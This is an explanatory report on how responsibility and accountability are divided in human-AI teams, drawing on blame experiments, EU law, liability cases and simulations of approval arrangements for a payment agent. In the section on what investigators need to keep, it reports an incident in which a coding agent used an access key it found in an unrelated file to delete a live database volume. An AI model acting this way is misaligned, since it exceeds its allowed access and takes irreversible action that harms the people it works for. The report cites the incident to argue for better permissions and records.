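In each pair of journeys, the same events happened, but in only one would Jane have arrived on time if she had chosen differently. If responsibility depended only on whether her choice made the difference, she would be much more responsible in that journey. Participants rated her only about 6.5 points higher on average, and the uncertainty range, from −0.75 to 13.78, just includes zero. Her rating also rose when her choice was wrong given what she knew at the time, while the AI's hardly changed. Participants held Jane more responsible than the AI in every type of journey.

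The rule that best fitted the average ratings was different for Jane and the AI. For Jane, it combined how far one would have expected her to choose differently with whether that would have helped. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with her average ratings, compared with 0.38 for the time she spent driving. For the AI, the best rule used driving time alone, which had a correlation of 0.96 with its average ratings, although those ratings varied little. If people judge a payment team in the same way, they will judge the manager by what the manager should have done and the AI by how much of the work it did.

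However, the combined rule best described the ratings of Jane for only 3 of the 50 participants, while her driving time best described them for 21. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that people may have different ideas of how responsibility works in such teams, or may differ in how carefully they thought about each journey. A formula that predicts what people think on average could therefore predict poorly what a particular head of finance will think.

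### When the partner is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. One is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people took more responsibility for a team's moral failure when their partner was an AI. In all four, participants read about an imagined two-member team that processed loans at a bank. An audit had traced a problem, such as discrimination or irresponsible lending, to the team, but participants did not learn which member had caused it. They used sliders to divide responsibility between a human employee and a partner, who was either an AI or another person. The employee was the participant in some versions and a stranger in others.

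| Experiment | Employee | Employee's responsibility, AI partner | Employee's responsibility, human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified client finances | Stranger | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: filing error | Stranger | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4: discrimination | Stranger | 64.1 | 55.1 |

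In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the employee with an AI partner, by 7 to 13 points out of 100. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances. It also appeared when participants judged themselves, although people usually try to shift blame to others.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, the extent to which people think a team member can choose freely. If people see the AI as bound by its instructions and its place in the organisation, they assume that the human partner had the real choice. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee as about 18 points more autonomous beside an AI than beside a colleague. Differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for around 44% of the effect on responsibility. The researchers found no support for two other possible explanations, that AI partners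 threaten people's sense of their own worth and that people think an AI has less of a mind.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so participants might have rated the employee as more autonomous because they had already decided to blame the employee. The researchers also did not preregister any of the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to an analysis plan beforehand. Finally, the participants had no job, colleague or customer at stake. Someone who risks dismissal over a €48,000 payment may be less willing to take the blame than someone moving a slider in an online survey.

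In the second and third experiments, answers were also 1.5 to 2 times as spread out with an AI partner as with a human one. Most participants with a human partner put the slider near the middle, which is sensible when nothing indicates who was at fault. Some people must have put much more than half of the responsibility on the AI, even though the average shifted toward giving it less.

Earlier research often found that people blame the AI more. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Berkeley Dietvorst and others, who found that people readily blamed an algorithm after an error, and Jean-François Bonnefon and others, who found that people blamed an AI more than a person for the same error. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that such studies mostly treated the person and the AI as separate, or had the person only receive the AI's output, whereas members of a team produce a result together.

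### When the AI limits the choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI reduces a person's options. Each of the 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each emergency had six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

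The correct action was available in each of the first nine emergencies, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Ratings of the developer did not differ measurably between the groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six available actions.

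No choice could have prevented the final crash, so a measure based on what would have changed the outcome gives all four groups a score of zero. Participants with two or more options probably didn't know the crash was unavoidable and thought they might have chosen better. Their feelings fit the degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting, better than the degree of responsibility.

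Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers might add a pointless option to make an overseer feel responsible. In a payment system, this could be a "reject" button that only sends the same payment back to the manager an hour later. In the experiment, people chose measurably better only when the AI left them a single action, and by then they contributed almost nothing except the occasional refusal. Accuracy is therefore little reason to stop at two options.

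### What might reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared how much responsibility people assigned themselves when they had an AI partner and when they had a human one. Studies in which people "blame the AI more" usually compare the AI with a person. Both findings can be true of the same people. In the first lending experiment, participants with an AI partner assigned themselves 47.8 points, which was slightly below the midpoint of the scale but 7 points more than participants with a human partner assigned themselves.

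Perceived freedom to choose could explain much of the rest. In the lending scenarios, nothing suggested that the AI restricted the employee, so participants could assume the employee was in charge. Jane visibly decided who should drive. The drone overseers with only one available action could see they had almost no choice, and felt less responsible. People who merely receive an algorithm's verdict have little control over it, so it is more natural to blame the algorithm or the company behind it.

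Blame probably also depends on what people know about the error. When participants know that the algorithm made the mistake, they have an obvious target. The lending scenarios left the cause open, so participants had to rely on assumptions about who normally decides. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite an intermediate case, in which Edmond Awad and others found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes.

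This explanation remains untested because none of the experiments described here varied the person's actual freedom, the visible cause of the error and the type of partner together. If it is right, colleagues who have never seen a payment manager's screen may assume after a loss that the manager was free to investigate, and the manager could become a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

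## How law and organisations assign accountability

The experiments above recorded whom people blame after something goes wrong. Lawmakers, courts and companies partly settle responsibility in advance by giving certain people oversight duties and deciding who must explain or pay for a bad decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides human oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only checks supplier invoices is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to evaluate the clerk's performance, because the Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk.

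The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the provider's duties. A provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
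- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system may comply if it acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which is a form of series approval. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

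Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors lowered the scores even of the trained physicians in Pakistan described earlier.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A clerk who understands the system but may not overrule it lacks the necessary authority. The article does not mention time, but someone with thirty seconds per case probably lacks the necessary support.

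Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that buys a recruitment system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these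 duties.

The same regulation softened a duty that also covers ordinary systems, including the payment agent. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to help them learn about it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

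The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the decisions.

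The court held that calculating a score can be a decision under Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank formally made the decision. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

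Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, considers it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. A lender whose staff often grant loans despite low scores might get a different result. The judgment sets no percentage of cases in which a lender must follow the score for it to count as a decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a supplier that is a limited company cannot invoke it. A self-employed electrician could, if losing a €4,000 payment would affect her seriously enough. If the AI recommends refusing her invoice and the manager always accepts its recommendations, the AI determines the outcome, and the manager's approval would probably not exempt the decision from Article 22.

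The comparison with SCHUFA isn't exact, because the same company uses the agent and employs the manager, and no outside firm keeps the method secret. But a court could reach the same result more directly, by finding that the company's own decision is based solely on automated processing and that the manager's approval is a formality.

As with approval rates, a high rate of agreement with the AI does not show whether the manager looks at the files. The company would need evidence that the manager considers information beyond the AI's verdict and can change the result. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides. Testing whether the manager catches planted errors would also help, since a good system may give the manager few reasons to override it.

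### Who can be liable

The payment agent cannot pay compensation. An AI agent has no legal personality or assets and cannot be a defendant, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake?* *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US consumer protection agency FTC, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. A claim therefore has to be against a person or an organisation.

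The deployer is usually the easiest to sue. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the AI had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of its cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

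Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. If the payment agent promised to pay a supplier by Friday, the company would then be bound much as if the clerk had made the promise.

A company can also become liable for something its agent had no authority to do. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that, under the doctrine of *ratification*, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If an agent allowed to order 100 machine parts orders 500, and the company finds out but uses them all, it will have difficulty refusing to pay for the extra 400.

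The Munich and Air Canada cases concerned what an AI told people, but on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on an agent's actions. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can find items on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

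The appeals court lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction.

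This runs against the proposal in the first section that responsibility should move towards developers as users lose control. But the ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that it rests on the facts presented, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the case has gone back to the lower court. The appeals court decided who probably accessed the site, but not who pays if the assistant buys the wrong thing. The answer might also differ for a purchasing agent that watches stock levels and places orders without being asked.

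Developers can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies employers with applicant-screening software. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, but it has not found that Workday discriminated.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people can claim for harm from defective AI systems without proving fault, if the system reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, so it would not cover the company's lost €48,000. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*). Whether the company can recover anything from the agent's developer will depend mainly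 on the contract between them.

Outsiders are less likely to sue the supervising employee, because courts in many countries hold employers liable for their staff's carelessness at work. Employees can still lose their jobs, and in extreme cases prosecutors charge them, as happened to the Uber operator. Medsker and Virmani argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on hidden workers, such as junior operators on short contracts, who are exposed to liability.

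A negligence claim against the manager would depend on what a reasonably careful person could have done in the same circumstances, including what the screen showed and how much time the manager had. The same evidence may also count against the company. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

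### Naming a person who will answer

Some organisations require a named person to answer for an agent's work. Singapore's government recommends this in the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched on 22 January 2026. Its chapter "Make humans meaningfully accountable" begins with the allocation of responsibilities inside and outside the organisation.

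CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* reports that Singapore's framework advises tying agents to a human user or a department that authorises their actions. Organisations should also agree with outside parties, such as model developers, on who bears which risks. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that they should divide responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* emphasises that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, including those they buy.

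In the payment company, the head of finance could answer for the agent's spending limit, the IT team for its access to the bank, and the manager for individual approvals. Assigning responsibility only to "the finance department" would be less useful, because the board would still have to find out whom to ask.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a stricter rule. Every contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify this.

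According to the Linux kernel documentation, the person who submits AI-assisted code must review all of it, check that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The submission should also include a separate "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. Readers can then see that an AI helped without thinking it is responsible for the code.

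This rule makes the proposer accountable before anyone else reviews the code. In the payment team, the clerk would sign for a payment that an agent had drafted, and the manager would still have to approve it. But the sign-off does not prove that anyone read the code. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin promised to document the policy but did not commit to enforcing it.

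### When the named person cannot refuse

When a payment has a named owner, the board knows whom to ask about it, but whether naming someone prevents bad payments depends on what that person can do. A kernel contributor who hasn't finished reviewing some code can usually submit it next week, while the payment manager may have 35 payments to approve by five o'clock. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes almost six hours. A manager with two hours can check only 12, and the manager's name on the other 23 records a review that did not happen. This is worse than having no record, because an investigator may believe it.

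Making the manager feel more responsible would not give them the four hours they lack. It might not improve the checks they do make either, since people in the circuit-board experiment felt responsible and still missed defects. That experiment did not test naming an owner, so doing so may still help when that person has enough time.

The named person also needs the power to refuse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, borrows the term *authority gradient* from aviation for differences in authority or experience so large that they impede communication, for example because a junior member hesitates to object. A junior clerk who "owns" the payment agent would face this problem if the head of finance wanted a doubtful payment made.

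The payment company should probably hold two people accountable, because the manager can refuse a payment but cannot change how the agent works, while the head of finance can change the agent but does not see the payments. The manager should answer for the individual checks, and the head of finance for the agent's settings and the number of payments the agent sends to the manager. If the agent sends more payments than the manager can check, the rest should wait and the head of finance should explain the delay.

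The company can check whether the manager's power to refuse is real by looking at past refusals. If the head of finance reversed every one within an hour, or the people who refused received worse appraisals, the company should not treat the manager's approval as an independent check. The competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires are a reasonable minimum for such a role, even where the Act does not apply.

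### What an investigator needs to know

When someone discovers a bad payment, an investigator has to reconstruct what each team member knew and could have done at the time. The table applies this to the bank-details fraud from the first section.

| Record | What to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | The invoice, amount and bank details, who or what drafted the proposal, and any later changes | Whether the clerk updated the supplier file before proposing the payment |
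| What each member saw | The documents the agent received and the screen shown to the manager | Whether the manager could have noticed the new bank details |
| Verdicts in order | Each verdict with its time and reasons, and whether the member had already seen another verdict | Whether the manager judged independently |
| Overrides | Who overruled whom, why, and what happened next | Whether someone had tried to stop the payment |
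| Permissions then in force | Spending limits, access rights, the agent's version, and who approved them | Who let the agent rely on a file that the clerk could edit |

The company should keep copies, because a link to the supplier file would show the current bank details instead of those the agent read. Permissions are easy to overlook. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. A log of the agent's commands would show the deletion, but not who had issued a key that could delete the volume or why the agent could read it.

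For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a fraud that an auditor finds a year later, and the logs may not include what a manager saw when reviewing a payment. But recording how long a manager looks at each payment is also a form of surveillance. The GDPR allows companies to process only the personal data they need for a given purpose and to keep it only as long as they need it, so they must set a retention period they can justify.

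Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, explain how such records could support a calculation of responsibility. *Provenance* here means a traceable record of how an outcome came about. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

Suppose an investigator replays the fraud many times in a test system, and the payment goes out in 90% of the runs. When the clerk cannot edit the supplier file alone, the payment goes out in only 20%, so the head of finance, who let the clerk edit it alone, contributed 0.7. When the agent instead flags recent changes to bank details, the payment goes out in 55%, so the developer contributed 0.35. These figures are invented. The investigator could run this test only if the company had kept the original inputs, permissions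 and version of the agent.

Under Hu and colleagues' rules, a party's share is proportional to this contribution, but only if a reasonably informed person in that role could have foreseen the harm. If the harm was foreseeable in both roles, the head of finance bears twice as much responsibility as the developer. Poor documentation does not excuse a party, because the test includes what that party should have known. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification. The rules set the two-to-one ratio but not the size of the remainder, so they do not divide responsibility completely.

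Liability to outsiders does not seem to require explicit provenance, although Hu and colleagues call it the only viable basis for making responsibility computable and actionable. The Munich court treated Google's summaries as Google's own statements, and that reasoning does not depend on how the AI came to link the publishers to scams. Provenance matters more inside the payment company, which has to decide what to repair, whether the manager was careless and whether to claim against the developer.

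### When agents delegate to other agents

Records become harder to interpret when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the manager tells an agent to clear the month's invoices. That agent asks a second agent to check the bank details. The second agent uses an outside service that confirms only that the account exists, then reports the details as "verified". The first agent takes this to mean that the account belongs to the supplier, and pays a fraudster. Each part did its own task correctly, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the fault.

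Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger using a term from management research, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. As a chain of delegation gets longer, each agent may pass on a small misunderstanding because the request breaks no explicit rule. If each handover has an independent 5% chance of losing an important condition, the condition survives five handovers only about 77% of the time.

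Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents question a request or ask a person when it is ambiguous, even if it seems safe. The paying agent could have asked what "verified" meant. Too many questions would bring back the routine approvals described earlier, so they recommend adjusting oversight to the task. Irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, need stricter "liability firebreaks" than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. In the payment team, this could mean that no chain of agents may release money to a new account until a person has renewed the chain's authority.

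Authority can also grow as agents pass it on. If an agent that may spend €5,000 gives ten others the same limit, those ten can together spend €50,000. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the original limit to the whole chain's combined spending.

An agent can also delegate to a person. The payment agent might ask the clerk to phone the supplier to confirm the new account, but give the clerk the number printed on the forged invoice, which the fraudster answers. A clerk who calls that number has done what the agent asked, so whoever designed the request has more to explain than the clerk, unless the clerk knew that the number should have come from an older contract.

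Tomašev and colleagues define delegation to include a transfer of accountability as well as authority. That makes sense between people or companies. An AI agent can receive a task and permission to carry it out, but for the reasons DeBardeleben gives, it cannot bear consequences as a person can. The company should therefore keep a person accountable for the whole chain of delegation, however many agents take part.

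Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different principle. An agent can refuse an output it receives, so it is responsible if it accepts. The paying agent was therefore responsible for accepting the word "verified", and its owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. If the company applied the same principle to its staff, though, a manager at the end of the chain would be responsible for accepting whatever arrived, even without the time or power to refuse it. Burgess does allow negligence elsewhere to shift the blame. He also suggests that the law could hold agents themselves responsible where tracing a decision to people becomes impractical, but the supplier would then have a claim against an agent that owns nothing.

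The owner might also deny having authorised the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographically signed authorisations that tie an agent's actions to a human principal and expire after a set time. Each payment could then carry proof of who had authorised the agent, up to what amount and until when. The signature would not show that this person knew which other agents would take part. The company could set each authorisation to expire after three months and require the head of finance to review the whole chain before signing a new one.

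## Testing an arrangement in a simulated environment

Before the payment company adopts an approval arrangement, it can test several on payments that move no real money. For a fair comparison, it has to hold everything except the arrangement fixed, including the mix of good and bad payments, the documents, the AI model and the supplier file as it stood on the day. The company can then vary who checks, who approves and what each member sees before giving a verdict. If it tried blind review in a quiet August and exposed review in the December rush, it could not tell whether a difference in results came from the arrangement or the season.

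The company needs at least six measures, because a single score would hide too much. For example, an arrangement that stops every payment would score perfectly on stopping bad ones, even though it also stops every good one.

| Measure | In the payment team |
|---|---|
| Wrongful acceptances | Share of bad payments that go out |
| Wrongful rejections | Share of good payments that the team stops |
| Cost | Staff time and AI charges per payment |
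| Delay | Time from proposal to release, especially for the slowest payments |
| Overrides | How often one member reverses another's verdict, and how often the reversal is right |
| Authority | Whether the person who has to explain a payment could have stopped it, with enough time and information to do so |

There are three ways to run such a test. A model can calculate the results from assumed error rates and rules of behaviour. Simulated participants, which are computer models (now usually language models), can stand in for the human members. Or real people can do the work in a simulated task. A calculation covers thousands of settings with little effort but includes only the behaviour its author put in. Real people bring habits that nobody thought to model, but each case takes up their time.

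### Shared errors or copied verdicts?

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare ways of reviewing a decision. Every case has a right answer and a wrong one. An AI agent judging alone is wrong with probability q. With probability ρ, all the agents on a case are right or wrong together; otherwise, they err independently. An agent that sees an earlier verdict copies it with probability η. Wang can therefore increase shared errors or copying without making any agent less accurate on its own.

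In one example, an agent proposes an answer, three others review it, and the majority decides. Each agent is right 90% of the time when judging alone, and ρ is 0.1. Without copying, all four agree in 69.1% of cases and the majority is wrong in 3.52%. If the reviewers copy the proposal 80% of the time, all four agree in 91.2% of cases and the majority is wrong in 9.64%. Copying therefore makes the team look more certain while nearly tripling its error rate. Under blind review, the error rate stays at 3.52% regardless of how readily the agents would otherwise copy.

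High agreement does not reveal its own cause. If one agent proposes and one equally accurate agent reviews, their visible verdicts differ with probability

2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(1 − η)

Shared errors and copying enter this formula in the same way. With q at 0.1, the two agents disagree in 3.6% of cases and are both wrong in 8.2%, whether the team has ρ at 0.8 and no copying or η at 0.8 and no shared errors. The company could not distinguish these two teams using a log of visible verdicts, however long.

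But blind review reduces joint errors from 8.2% to 1% in the team that copies, while they stay at 8.2% in the team with shared errors. For the second team, the company would need a different source of evidence, such as a call to the supplier. It can find out which problem it has by hiding the proposal from the reviewer in a random selection of cases.

Wang then compared 86 arrangements in 16,200 settings. Each setting combined a level of accuracy, shared errors and copying with a price for human judgment, a cost for keeping verdicts blind, and a budget. For each setting, Wang calculated which affordable arrangement made the fewest errors.

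The best place for human judgment depends on how often the agents make the same errors. In one group of settings, people are wrong in 20% of cases and agents in 10%, agents copy half the time, and a human judgment costs four times as much as an agent's. The budget covers three human judgments per case. If the agents err independently, the best arrangement uses no people. One agent proposes an answer, six others review the case without seeing it, and the majority decides. Under Wang's assumptions, this team is wrong in about 0.3% of cases.

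If the agents always err together, seven of them are wrong in 10% of cases, the same as one. The best arrangement is then to have a person propose, an agent review blind and a second person settle disagreements, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, which is wrong in 7.2% of cases. People err twice as often as agents here, but adding a person's independent judgment reduces errors more than adding another copy of the same agent.

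That result from Wang's model depends on the generous assumption that people never copy an agent and that their errors are independent of everyone else's. The experiments on automation bias suggest otherwise. If the second person copied the agent in half of the disagreements, the error rate would rise from 7.2% to 8.6%, halving the advantage over a single agent.

Wang also distinguishes auditing a decision from the power to override it. In the four-agent example with heavy copying, the unanimous verdicts are wrong about 6.5% of the time. A person who is wrong 20% of the time and overrules a random sample of these verdicts would make the results worse. An audit that finds the right answer afterwards, for example by asking the supplier, doesn't change the current decision but shows the company how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

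Testing an arrangement can cost more than it saves. Wang simulated an organisation that chose its arrangement by repeatedly paying to observe its reviewers, both before and after they saw another verdict. With heavy copying, its error rate was 1.77%, compared with 3.52% for a fixed team of four blind agents. The fixed team still did slightly better overall, because the observations cost more than the avoided errors were worth. The same happened in five of the six environments. The exception was one in which people were more accurate than agents, which made the fixed team a poor choice from the start.

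The payment company should therefore test mainly when the result could change its choice, and stop collecting observations once the choice is clear. Its analysis also has to allow for copying. When Wang's organisation had the same records but assumed that nobody copied, it chose the wrong arrangement in 9.82% of cases.

### Counting who has to watch whom

Wang's model measures errors and costs but not whether the people responsible for a decision have authority over it. Aviation researchers have tried to measure this, partly because the law is clear about who is responsible for a flight. Amy Pritchett, a professor who studies teams of people and automation, points out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that under US rules the pilot in command is legally responsible, however much automation is in use.

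*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) treats a mismatch between authority and responsibility as a source of work. If one party performs an action and another is responsible for the result, the responsible party has to obtain information, monitor the action and perhaps intervene. The simulation adds a monitoring action for each such mismatch.

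The simulated scenario has one air traffic controller and three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The researchers combined five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility, to get 25 arrangements. The total demand on each party, including monitoring, depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority. Dividing the tasks about equally between the crews and the controller required them to exchange the most information for the tasks themselves.

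Suppose the payment company lets the AI approve all 10,000 payments a year but still holds the manager responsible for each one. If the manager spends one minute monitoring each payment, monitoring will take about 167 hours a year. A chart of tasks would omit this work and show that the manager has nothing left to do.

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, describes two ways to measure mismatches on the flight deck. The static measure counts the functions that the automation performs while the pilot is responsible for the outcome. The dynamic measure uses a simulated flight to record how often, and for how long, the pilot has to monitor.

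The simulations compared four ways of dividing the work during descent and approach. When simulated pilots had no limit on how much they could do at once, they performed an average of 543 actions per flight in the most automated arrangement and 773 in the mostly manual one. That difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in the actions' total duration. Pilots performed the most actions, an average of 902, in a mixed arrangement where the automation managed the route and the pilot managed the descent. In that arrangement, the pilot had to both operate the controls and monitor the automation.

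Pritchett, Kim and Feigh continued this approach in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), which argues for examining several measures together because improving one may worsen another. Its companion paper, *Modeling human automation function allocation*, explains that many effects appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations, particularly when team members' tasks depend closely on one another. For example, a count of mismatches would not show that most of the payment manager's monitoring falls in the last two hours before the bank's cut-off.

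These models show how much monitoring an arrangement demands, but not whether people will do it. Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately used agents that act instantly and never make mistakes, to isolate problems in the arrangement. The company can reject an arrangement without testing it on anyone if even a perfect manager would need nine hours a day, but if the figure is two hours, it still has to find out how much monitoring a real manager will do.

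### A team whose members are all language models

Calculations are usually based on the assumption that a team member who notices something important tells the others. Researchers can use simulated participants to examine whether this happens. In *Collaborative Gym*, an environment by Shao and colleagues, an AI agent and its collaborators share a workspace where they can exchange messages, run analyses and edit a result without taking turns. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé used it in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) to test whether approval gates help a team use what its members know.

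The teams worked on 38 archaeology tasks from DiscoveryBench, a collection of data-analysis problems. In one task, they had to find the century in which house sizes and daggers declined together for the second time. Each team had an AI agent and one or two simulated people. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 played every member. One simulated person had private instructions to focus on the data and calculations, and the other on the meaning of the question and the support for the answer.

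The researchers compared four ways of organising the teams:

- An unstructured team had the workspace and no further rules.
- A team with a shared record began by writing down who knew what, who would do what and what evidence the answer needed.
- A team with preassigned gates had to get approval for certain types of action from members the researchers had chosen.
- A team with both a record and gates used the record to decide for itself which actions needed approval, and from whom.

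Including the AI working alone, there were 13 set-ups. The researchers ran each one three times on every task, for 1,482 sessions in total. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The AI alone averaged 0.71, with a standard error of 0.05. The table gives the teams' averages, with standard errors in brackets.

| Organisation | AI and data specialist | AI and researcher | AI and both |
|---|---|---|---|
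| Unstructured | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.06) |
| Shared record only | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.06) |
| Preassigned gates only | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.06) |
| Shared record and gates the team assigned | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

Based on the averages, adding people to an unstructured team appears to make it worse, and a team of three appears to do best when it assigns its own gates. Both findings are tentative given the standard errors. The largest gain is 0.13 (from 0.63 to 0.76), and if the two results were independent, it would have a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% range of roughly −0.02 to 0.28.

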